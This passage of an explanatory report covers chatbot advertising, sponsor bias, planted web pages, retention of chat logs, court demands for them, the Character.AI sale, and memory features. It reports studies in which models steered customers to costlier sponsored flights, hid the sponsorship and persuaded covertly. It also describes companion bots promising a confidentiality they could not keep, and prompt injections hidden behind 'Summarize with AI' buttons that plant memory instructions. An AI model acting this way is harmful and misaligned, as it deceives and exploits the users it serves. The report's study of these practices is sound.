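| Training that rewards a product | The model's developer | No | Stays in the weights |
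| Web pages written for chatbots | Any seller | Yes, one with web search | Possible only if the user pastes in or opens such a page |
| Preferences from ordinary training text | Nobody in particular | No | Stays in the weights |

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

Chat service users normally can't see the company's instructions to the model. Researchers working on ad auctions have already written instructions for putting ads in answers. The code in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) includes instructions for the model to answer in three sentences, mention the advertiser exactly once and connect the ad to the answer "very naturally".

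Models tend to comply even when the instruction to favour a sponsor is mild. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. Each customer could choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost almost half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning mode and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

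The recommendations also depended on what customers revealed about themselves. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent to those who seemed poor. In a second test, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about price, flight time or stops, so a customer who checked those facts would have found nothing wrong.

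Models that anyone can download behave similarly. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten of them, with 100 trials each. The models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time overall, with individual rates from 17 to 81 per cent. In another test, the instructions promoted payday lenders and the user described money trouble. The ten models mentioned a lender or payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies. Running a model at home therefore protects the user from sponsors only because no sponsor writes the instructions.

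Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations across the ten models fell to 1.0 per cent, and the rate for two OpenAI models fell from 53 per cent to zero. The table shows the user both prices, so it probably works best when price is the main difference. It can't help if the company's software never gives the model the cheaper option.

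### How often people notice

While the flight experiments measured only what models write, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied customers' choices in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. Each version of the shop had about 400 participants.

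| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

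The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Choosing at random would have given 20 per cent, but most people scored zero. In the version with open persuasion and no labels, only 22.3 per cent reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books.

Labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label on the book without realising that the description beside it was a sales pitch. The chatbots also did much of their persuading by adding warnings to the other books or describing them flatly, which a label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal.

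The format of the ad matters more than the switch from search to chat. Moving sponsored books to the top of a chatbot's suggestions added about 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and letting the model argue for them added another 34. A labelled ad below an answer is closer to the first case. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of the answer is therefore important, because breaking it could make ads much more effective.

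Choosing a book was a low-stakes decision, and participants were not spending their own money. About a third kept their book when offered a dollar instead, with no significant difference between versions. People might be harder to persuade about a car or a mortgage. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser could target the customers most likely to want its product.

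An earlier experiment also suggests that disclosure is a weak safeguard. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that either put personalised ads in its answers or showed no ads. Of those shown a disclosure, 49 per cent noticed no ads. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but found the practice manipulative once they learned of it.

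The large services mostly avoid placing ads inside answers, but *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google can place ads inside its AI Overviews in some markets, as well as above and below them.

### Pages written for chatbots

A seller that can't buy a place in the answer can try to get one by changing what the model reads. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested how well this works on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave the models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

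A small difference in ratings was enough to end this advantage. In head-to-head tests, the models chose an invented brand half the time if its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. Marketing copy also worked. When specifications were identical, the models chose an invented brand 73 per cent of the time if its description cited made-up clinical evidence, but only 12 per cent of the time if it mentioned limited stock. Such claims are easy to make up, and the models had no way to check them. When all nine invented brands used the same kind of copy, the models again chose the real brand in 94 per cent of trials, so sellers may end up competing without gaining much, while users read worse information.

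The method also works on live services. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published a fake article on his own website calling himself a champion hot-dog eater, and within a day chatbots were repeating it. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google has since updated its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, and describes the change as a clarification of existing rules. Filtering such pages is difficult. In a study of planted content in AI research tools, reported by Search Engine Journal, none of three defences stopped the attack without making the results worse.

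Some companies have tried to make chatbots favor them over the long term. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opens the user's chatbot with a prewritten request that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows planted text as if it came from the user. If it succeeds, the stored memory can bias later conversations on other subjects.

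An offline model cannot search the web, so it will not find planted pages on its own, but it can still read one that the user pastes in. If developers collect planted pages for training, those pages can also influence the weights of a later model, including any downloaded copy.

### Brand preferences in the weights

Models favour some brands even when nobody instructs them to and they read no web pages. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. The questions came from imagined customers with different priorities, such as saving money or protecting the environment. Averaged across the topics, the brand, place or institution that each model recommended most appeared in the top five suggestions in 76 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 71 per cent of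 Gemini's and 70 per cent of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, included Samsung in every answer about smartphones.

The American models favored American companies more than sales or rankings would suggest. The effect is a commercial bias, even if no company intended it.

To find where such preferences come from, Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand, then to recommend and pick one, in each of 42 product categories. In 26 categories, the brand the models picked most often differed from the one they named most often. They most often named Nike, Chrome, WhatsApp and Google search but picked Brooks, Firefox, Signal and DuckDuckGo. The models often passed over big advertisers, which is some evidence against the idea that companies already sell these recommendations.

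Parikh traced the change through three families of models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. After the first stage, learning from a huge body of text, the models already linked the recommended brands with phrases such as "I recommend". Learning from example answers mostly left the choice of brand unchanged. Preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers is better, then raised the share of recommended brands by 11 to 24 percentage points. Almost no brands appeared in the preference data. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one family, Parikh found the recommended brand in a preferred answer only three times.

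Other models had judged many of the pairs used in preference training, and their brand preferences may have carried over. GPT-4o judged pairs for one model family, and preference training moved that family's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o favours. This comparison is approximate because Parikh used a later version of GPT-4o than the one that judged the pairs.

A developer could use the same stage to favour a sponsor, for example by choosing a judge that gives higher ratings to answers that mention the sponsor's products. No company is publicly known to have sold this kind of influence. If one did, searching the training data for the brand's name might not reveal it, because Parikh's models changed their preferences even though the data contained hardly any brand names.

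One preference did match a company's own interest. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 per cent of answers, compared with 15 per cent for other companies' models. This may not be deliberate promotion, because developers train models to know their own names. Google's models, however, recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

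Web search doesn't necessarily correct these preferences. Claude Opus 5.5 had search available in all 42 categories and used it in none.

An offline model receives no current instructions from sponsors, but its weights keep any preferences it learned in training. These preferences stay the same after the download, so nobody can later adjust them to suit a particular user or sell them to a new sponsor. Anyone with the same file can measure them.

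### Paid placement in search and feeds

Google and Facebook both began without ads, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*. Some early search engines went further than Google later did by selling places in the results themselves. In 2002 the FTC told search companies to clearly distinguish paid results from the rest. In 2013 it wrote again because the labels had become harder to see.

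Ad labels don't address bias in the unpaid ranking. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service prominently and pushing rivals down the page, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission's evidence included results from about 1.7 billion searches. Social media feeds are harder to study because each person sees a different one. In 2020, with Meta's help, researchers switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the usual ranking.

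A chatbot's answer is harder to check for bias than a page of search results. Someone who distrusts the first search result can scroll down to the others, but a chatbot may name one product without mentioning any alternatives. An outsider can detect the bias only by asking many times.

### Testing OpenAI's promise

OpenAI states on its help page that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers "have no ability to shape, rank, or alter" them. When it announced the ad test, it also promised that it optimises answers to be most helpful to the user. An outsider can check part of this by asking the same questions with and without ads. The best comparison is between the ordinary Free plan and its ads-free option, because they differ less than Free and Plus, which may use different models.

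Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain brand of running shoe in 20 per cent of answers on the ads-free option, and the tester wants to be able to detect a rise to 25 per cent where ads appear. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers needed from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The tester therefore needs about 2,180 answers in all. With only 100 from each plan, the tester would find the same rise statistically significant about 14 per cent of the time. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

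The test needs some care:

- Ask many different questions. About 218 questions, each asked five times on each plan, would supply 1,090 answers per plan. Asking one question 1,090 times would measure only that question.
- Start a new chat each time, with memory off, the same location and the same search setting. Temporary chats show no ads, so they can't stand in for the ad-supported plan.
- Alternate between the plans on the same days. Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored-flight rate of 45 per cent for GPT-4o, while the earlier study's results implied about 71 per cent, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model behind the name.
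- Choose the brand in advance. Someone who checks 20 brands should expect about one false alarm, and correcting for that raises the requirement to about 2,070 answers per plan.
- Read a sample of answers by hand. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, a fault in the automatic grading produced a sponsored rate of 4.7 per cent when the true figure was probably around ten times higher.

Because the ads-free option limits messages, the tester would have to spread the questions over many days or accounts. Any remaining difference in tools or models could also make the answers differ. Volunteers could share the work, with a coin toss deciding who switches ads off.

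If each plan mentioned the brand in 20 per cent of its 1,090 answers, the result would rule out a difference of more than about 3.4 percentage points either way. No outside group appears to have published such a comparison yet.

Even if ChatGPT's answers were the same with ads and without, they could be equally biased, because OpenAI could have trained a preference into a model that serves both plans. A tester could look for this by recording how often ChatGPT recommends a set of brands before and after some of them start advertising, and comparing the change with that of brands that never advertise. The tester could also compare ChatGPT with other companies' models. If ChatGPT began to recommend an advertiser far more often than they did, that would be a reason to look closer, although the advertiser might also have improved its product or published many web pages written for chatbots.

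## Who keeps chat logs, for how long, and who can obtain them

Chat services store conversations for reasons unrelated to ads. Users want to reopen old chats, and companies want text for training new models and records for investigating abuse. Someone who pays for an ad-free plan still leaves a chat log, which the police, an opponent in a lawsuit, a hacker or the company's next owner might obtain.

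### How long the services keep personal chats

The table covers personal accounts, free and paid. Paying usually makes no difference to how long the provider keeps chats.

| Service | How long it keeps a chat | Does it train on chats by default? | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, with an opt-out | Current help pages |
| Claude | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to five years for training if the user agrees | The user has to choose | 2025 |
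| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 or 36 | Yes, while the activity setting is on | 2026 |
| Meta AI | No fixed limit | Yes, with no general opt-out in the US | 2025 |
| Copilot | 18 months | Yes in most countries, with an opt-out | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No fixed limit, on servers in China | Yes, with an opt-out | 2025 |

The entry for ChatGPT is based on OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, which also warns that archiving a chat does not delete it. OpenAI may keep copies of temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, not for training, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one.

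Anthropic deletes a chat from its servers within 30 days of the user deleting it, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. In 2025 it began asking Claude users whether it could train on their chats, and users had to answer by 8 October to keep using the service (Anthropic, 2025). The pop-up that asked had its switch already set to "on", so a user who clicked through without changing it agreed to let Anthropic keep new chats for up to five years.

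Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, though users can choose a different period, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a page that tracks changes to the notice. Someone who starts three chats a day would have about 1,640 conversations on file after 18 months. If the user turns the activity setting off, Google still keeps each chat for up to 72 hours (Google, 2025), so the same person would have about nine on file. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* points out that a user who doesn't return to a chat within 72 hours then can't continue it.

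Older services follow similar rules, so a chat log doesn't usually last longer than a search history. Google's search history has the same 18-month default for newer accounts. Meta keeps most Facebook records for as long as the account exists and, according to its help pages, can take up to 90 days to erase them after the owner deletes the account.

Staff at all these companies can read some chats. OpenAI lets authorised employees and contractors read them to investigate abuse, handle support requests and legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Anthropic mostly limits access to chats that its safety software flags and chats that users submit as feedback or allow for training. Google separates a sample of Gemini chats from users' accounts and gives it to reviewers, some of whom work for other companies. Microsoft also uses human reviewers for Copilot, and DeepSeek's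 terms let it monitor conversations to improve its service. Meta's terms permit manual review of chats with Meta AI, and in August 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors rating those chats had seen users' names, phone numbers and photos.

### Business accounts and APIs

Companies that buy access for their staff, or whose software sends requests to a model through an API, usually get stricter privacy terms. None of the services in this table trains on the customer's chats by default.

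| Service | How long it keeps a chat | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators decide, then up to 30 days after deletion | 2025 |
| OpenAI API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; some features store more | 2025 |
| Claude API | 30 days, with exceptions | Current help page |
| Gemini app in Google Workspace | Up to 18 months | April 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | As long as the customer's own retention policy requires | 2025 |

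The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and the Claude entry from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Anthropic keeps API data longer if it needs to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Google also promised that human reviewers would not read chats in Workspace, its office software for organisations.

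Some API customers can negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers. Ordinary subscribers can't buy this, but they may get it indirectly through an app whose developer has such an agreement. The developer may still keep its own log.

On a business account, the employer's administrators decide how long an employee's chats are kept, and they can often search them. An employee who wants to ask about a dispute with their manager therefore has more reason to avoid the company's ChatGPT account than a personal one.

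### What deletion removes

When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, it disappears from their list at once. OpenAI aims to remove it from its servers within 30 days, though several kinds of copies can last longer.

- OpenAI makes an exception for chats that it has de-identified, meaning that it has removed names and other details that point to the user. As AOL's search logs showed, the remaining details can still identify someone.
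- Providers keep some chats that break their rules. An older version of Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, from 2024, set a limit of two years for flagged prompts and answers and seven years for the scores that its safety software had given them.
- Gemini chats that a human reviewer has read are no longer connected to the user's account, so deleting the original does not delete them. Google kept them for up to three years.
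- A model that has already trained on the chat keeps whatever its weights absorbed. Deletion only stops the provider from using the chat in later training.
- A court can order a provider to keep chats that it would otherwise delete. Lawyers call this a legal hold.

OpenAI keeps files uploaded to a custom version of ChatGPT until the user deletes that version, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If ChatGPT quotes an email from a connected account, the quote stays in the chat log even after the user disconnects the account and ends ChatGPT's access to it.

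### The New York Times case

The best-known legal hold on chat logs arose from a copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other news organisations joined the suit. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, and they argued that people who used it to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats.

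In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Team and $200-a-month Pro plans, as well as ordinary API customers. It excluded Enterprise and Edu accounts, and it had no effect on customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. A month later, OpenAI reported that it was still storing some user data from April to September because the newspapers wanted it kept. OpenAI restricted access to a small legal and security team and said it would not hand over the data "at this time". It no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

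A separate dispute concerned older chats, from December 2022 to November 2024. In July 2025 the newspapers asked for a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed by its own software, and the newspapers accepted, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the chats that involved the newspapers' work.

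Wang rejected that proposal on 7 November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. In early December, she refused to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders.

OpenAI had argued that most of the chats had nothing to do with journalism. The judges said they could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on how people generally use ChatGPT. Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. The judges considered users' privacy but thought it was protected well enough by the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a court order limiting who could see the logs. OpenAI also cited an earlier case in which a court gave more protection to secretly recorded phone calls. Stein said that case was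 different because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

OpenAI stores tens of billions of logs, so any single chat was unlikely to be in the sample of 20 million. Frequent ChatGPT users were more likely to have at least one chat included. If the sample was drawn at random from 20 billion chats, each chat had a 1 in 1,000 chance of inclusion. Someone with 100 chats in the pool would have about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one in the sample, and someone with 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance. The real pool may have been larger or smaller. Most people would never find out whether their chats were in the sample, because it no longer includes their names.

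In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. It is unclear how the judge responded. On 2 November both sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

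Deleting chats promptly protects users, but once a lawsuit begins, it can look like destroying evidence. A provider can avoid much of this problem by never storing the chats.

### Police and chat logs

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what the police can obtain from companies that store people's messages. With a subpoena, they can usually get basic account details such as a name, payment information and IP addresses. For the content of messages, they generally need a search warrant approved by a judge. Congress wrote the law long before today's chatbots, and it is less certain how far it protects a conversation with the company's own software. OpenAI asks US police for a warrant before it hands over chats.

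Governments have made relatively few known requests for chatbot data. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 71 government requests and handed over data from 132 accounts. Government requests to Google cover hundreds of thousands of accounts in a typical half-year. Requests for chatbot data have probably increased since then, as more people have confided in chatbots and more investigators have thought to ask for it.

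Police can also find chats without going to the provider, since anyone who can unlock a phone with the app signed in can usually read the whole history. When US prosecutors charged a man in October 2025 with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, they cited his exchanges with ChatGPT, including a question about whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire.

Providers sometimes contact the police themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that its reviewers could report a user who seemed to pose an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The following February, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over its content but had not told the police. After heavy criticism, it promised to report such cases more readily. That change may prevent attacks, but it also means more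 people's chats will reach the police on a reviewer's judgement.

### What courts have done with search histories

Prosecutors have used searches as evidence for two decades, and past cases suggest how chats may be used. At Casey Anthony's 2011 murder trial in Florida, prosecutors told the jury that someone had visited a page about chloroform 84 times on the family's computer. The designer of the software that produced that figure later found that there had been only one visit. The jury acquitted Anthony of murder.

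The reasons people give in chats can help either side in court. If a novelist asks a chatbot about undetectable poisons for a chapter, the log includes an innocent explanation that a search history would lack. A chat can also record an incriminating motive that a search would not reveal.

Police have also worked backwards from a search to the person who made it. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, detectives asked Google for everyone who had searched for the house's address in the previous 15 days. Google found eight accounts, five of them apparently in Colorado, and the results led police to three teenagers. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not endorse such warrants in general. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a similar search in December 2025, and several justices reasoned that people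 who use Google have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their general searches.

Investigators have tried the same approach with a chatbot. In October 2025 Forbes reported that US agents had used a warrant to ask OpenAI who wrote particular prompts. An undercover agent had been talking to the suspected operator of a child abuse website, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the exchanges. This request concerned one known conversation, but a provider could also use a language model to search its logs by meaning and list everyone who had discussed a subject, however they worded it. A warrant for that kind of search would reach far more innocent people than one for an exact address.

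### Lawsuits and the question of privilege

The Stored Communications Act has no exception that lets a private person use an ordinary subpoena to get the content of someone's messages from a provider. An opponent in a divorce or employment case therefore usually asks the other side for their chats, and a court can penalise anyone who deletes relevant ones after a dispute begins. The newspapers could demand logs from OpenAI because they were suing it.

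Conversations with a lawyer are normally exempt from this kind of demand. In February 2026, two federal courts considered whether any such protection extends to conversations with a chatbot and reached different results.

Bradley Heppner, a former chief executive facing fraud charges in New York, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning he was under investigation. Federal agents found 31 of these documents on devices they seized from his home. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect them, because the privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for getting legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to government authorities.

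Heppner also relied on the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected that argument because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. He suggested the result might have been different if they had, since a lawyer's agent can share the lawyer's protection.

In Michigan, Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company sought records of her use of ChatGPT in preparing the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request, treating the chats as her own work product. People lose that protection if they show the material to their opponent or make it likely that the opponent will see it. Patti did not think typing it into ChatGPT did either, describing chatbots as "tools, not persons".

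The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so her preparation counted as legal work, while Heppner had lawyers and worked without their direction. Both are trial-court decisions, which other judges need not follow. Rakoff's point about the privacy policy would not have applied to an offline model, because no company would have received the text. But the software would still not have been a lawyer, and the agents would still have found any copies saved on the devices.

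Sam Altman argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI should be privileged, like those with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would protect users, but it would also help OpenAI resist demands like the newspapers'. Until a legislature adopts one, it is safer to assume that a court can order disclosure of relevant chats.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators can also compel companies to explain how they handle chats. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI's owner, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked, among other things, how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. Such inquiries usually seek policies, internal documents and aggregate figures, so they are less likely to expose individual chats than a lawsuit over the chats themselves.

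A regulator may have less success with a company based in another country. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored that data, found the answers inadequate, and blocked the service. Chinese authorities can demand data from DeepSeek under Chinese law, and a user in Europe or the United States would have little chance of learning about such a demand or challenging it.

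### Shared links, open databases and breaches

Many chats have become public because users shared them. When someone shares a chat, the service usually creates a web page with a copy of it that anyone with the address can open. If a search engine finds the page and the service has not told search engines to ignore it, the chat can appear in search results.

In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. Users had ticked a box to make them discoverable, but many seem to have misunderstood what it meant. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so and asked search engines to drop the pages. By then other people had copied many of the conversations, and deleting the original chat doesn't remove those copies. 404 Media reported on a collection of nearly 100,000. In August, Forbes found more than 370,000 Grok conversations in search results, although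 xAI hadn't given users a box to tick.

Unsecured databases can expose chats that users never chose to share. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the internet that required no password and contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat history. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, but it isn't known whether anyone else had found it first. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher had been able to read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to other companies' models, because the app's developer had misconfigured its database.

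The retention table leaves out the risk from apps built on another company's model. A person who uses ChatGPT's or Claude's models through such an app leaves a log with the app's company too, and a strict policy at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't protect that log if the app's company is careless.

Errors at the largest companies have been less serious so far. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of about 1.2 per cent of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

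### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. Its owner filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company was spending far more than it earned, according to court documents that Koebler (2026) reported on in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. It proposed to sell substantially all its assets, including its users' accounts and chats.

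Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, put the number of accounts at about 21 million, at least 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The records include chats, IP addresses, locations and "risk scores". According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), the company stored every exchange on its servers.

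US bankruptcy law lets a company sell personal data if the sale is consistent with its privacy policy. If the policy forbids the sale, the court must get advice from an independent consumer privacy ombudsman before approving it. Character.AI argued that its policy permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous", Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

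The chatbots had given more reassuring answers to users who asked them directly. One reply quoted by the Justice Department described the chat as a "safe, confidential space". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in a test by two consumer groups, a bot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The bots could not keep such a promise, and the company still put the chats up for sale.

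The judge at first encouraged Character.ai to consider an ombudsman. By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment, and the Justice Department's office chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*, Oregon Department of Justice). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had also proposed nine conditions to protect users' data, but the company's draft sale contract contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

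On 2 December Character.ai named the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered more than $32 million for the brand, apps, AI models and other assets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". The buyer will receive chat histories so that people can keep using their accounts, but it will not receive under-18s' accounts or the data associated with them.

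The explanation is reasonable, since a companion app without its users' histories would lose much of its appeal. But according to Harrison Dupré, the buyer was formed only on 13 November and revealed its financial backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, under pressure from the court. Its bid, which also covered the software and brand, works out at about $1.70 for each account not known to belong to a minor, so the chats could be sold without being worth much individually.

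Excluding minors also depends on the company identifying them. Some teenagers give a false age, so some of their conversations will probably go to the buyer. Jones adds that the models may have learned from data the company had no right to use. Removing a child's account does not remove what a model learned from it.

The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, at which the judge could approve it, reject it or add conditions. Forty-two attorneys general oppose the sale. If the judge approves it, the company expects to complete it around 31 December.

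### Chat logs without advertising

The view that chat logs are harmless if the company does not advertise on them is partly right. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to profile each user or connect chats with purchases, and gains less from keeping old conversations. For most people, ads are also the more likely way for a chat to affect them, because few will ever have their chats demanded in court.

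But a court order, a breach or a sale can expose the chats themselves, which OpenAI does not give its advertisers. Heppner's documents came from Claude, which shows no ads. DeepSeek's open database was unrelated to advertising too, and the order in the New York Times case treated paying subscribers like free users. Subscription companies also have reasons to keep chats for a long time, such as training, for which Anthropic keeps data for five years.

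Keeping fewer chat logs reduces these risks more than removing ads does. An individual can turn off the use of their chats for training, use temporary chats for sensitive questions and delete old conversations before any dispute begins. Someone who had three chats a day, all temporary, would normally have about 90 on OpenAI's servers at any time, no matter how many years they had used the service.

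## What memory features and connected accounts add

A chat log stays in one place until the user reopens the chat or someone else obtains it. A memory feature copies details from the log into later conversations, and a connected account supplies details that the user never typed into a chat. An assistant with both can give better answers, but it handles far more private text, some of it written by other people.

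### How a chat service remembers

Because the model is stateless, a service can remember a user only by saving text and sending it to the model again. ChatGPT keeps a list of saved memories, which are short notes the model writes when the user asks it to remember something or when a detail looks useful for later. Since April 2025, it has also drawn on past chats in general, including details the user never asked it to save. Users can view and edit saved memories, but the material from past chats is harder to inspect.

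Other services use different methods, outlined in *PromptPET*, a paper on disguising prompts (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026). Some summarise old conversations, some extract people, things and the links between them, and some search old chats for passages relevant to the current request. Services need these shortcuts because whole histories are too long. At WildChat's averages, three chats a day for 18 months would come to 1.2 million tokens even if each had only one question and answer, while a hundred notes of 20 tokens each take up 2,000.

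A service can use embeddings to find stored notes relevant to a new request, just as OpenAI uses them to match ads to chats. It compares the request's embedding with those of the notes and picks the closest. Other services put the same summary of the person at the start of every conversation. Retrieval sometimes misses a relevant note, while a fixed summary can add irrelevant personal details, such as a divorce, to a request for a recipe.

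The software then inserts the chosen text into the context window, usually near the company's instructions, where the user can't see it. Unless the software adds a label, a detail from last year looks the same as one the user has just typed.

### A health remark and a job application

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in March which trains run to her sister's town. She adds that she has just been diagnosed with epilepsy and can't drive until the autumn.

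1. The provider stores the chat.
2. The memory software runs the chat through a model, which writes a note such as "Has epilepsy, can't drive until October". The service saves the note under her account.
3. In June she starts a new chat and asks for a cover letter for a job as a regional sales manager. The job involves travel, so the embedding of her request lies close to that of the note about driving.
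4. The software puts the note into the context window with her request.
5. The model writes a letter offering to visit clients by train while her epilepsy keeps her from driving.

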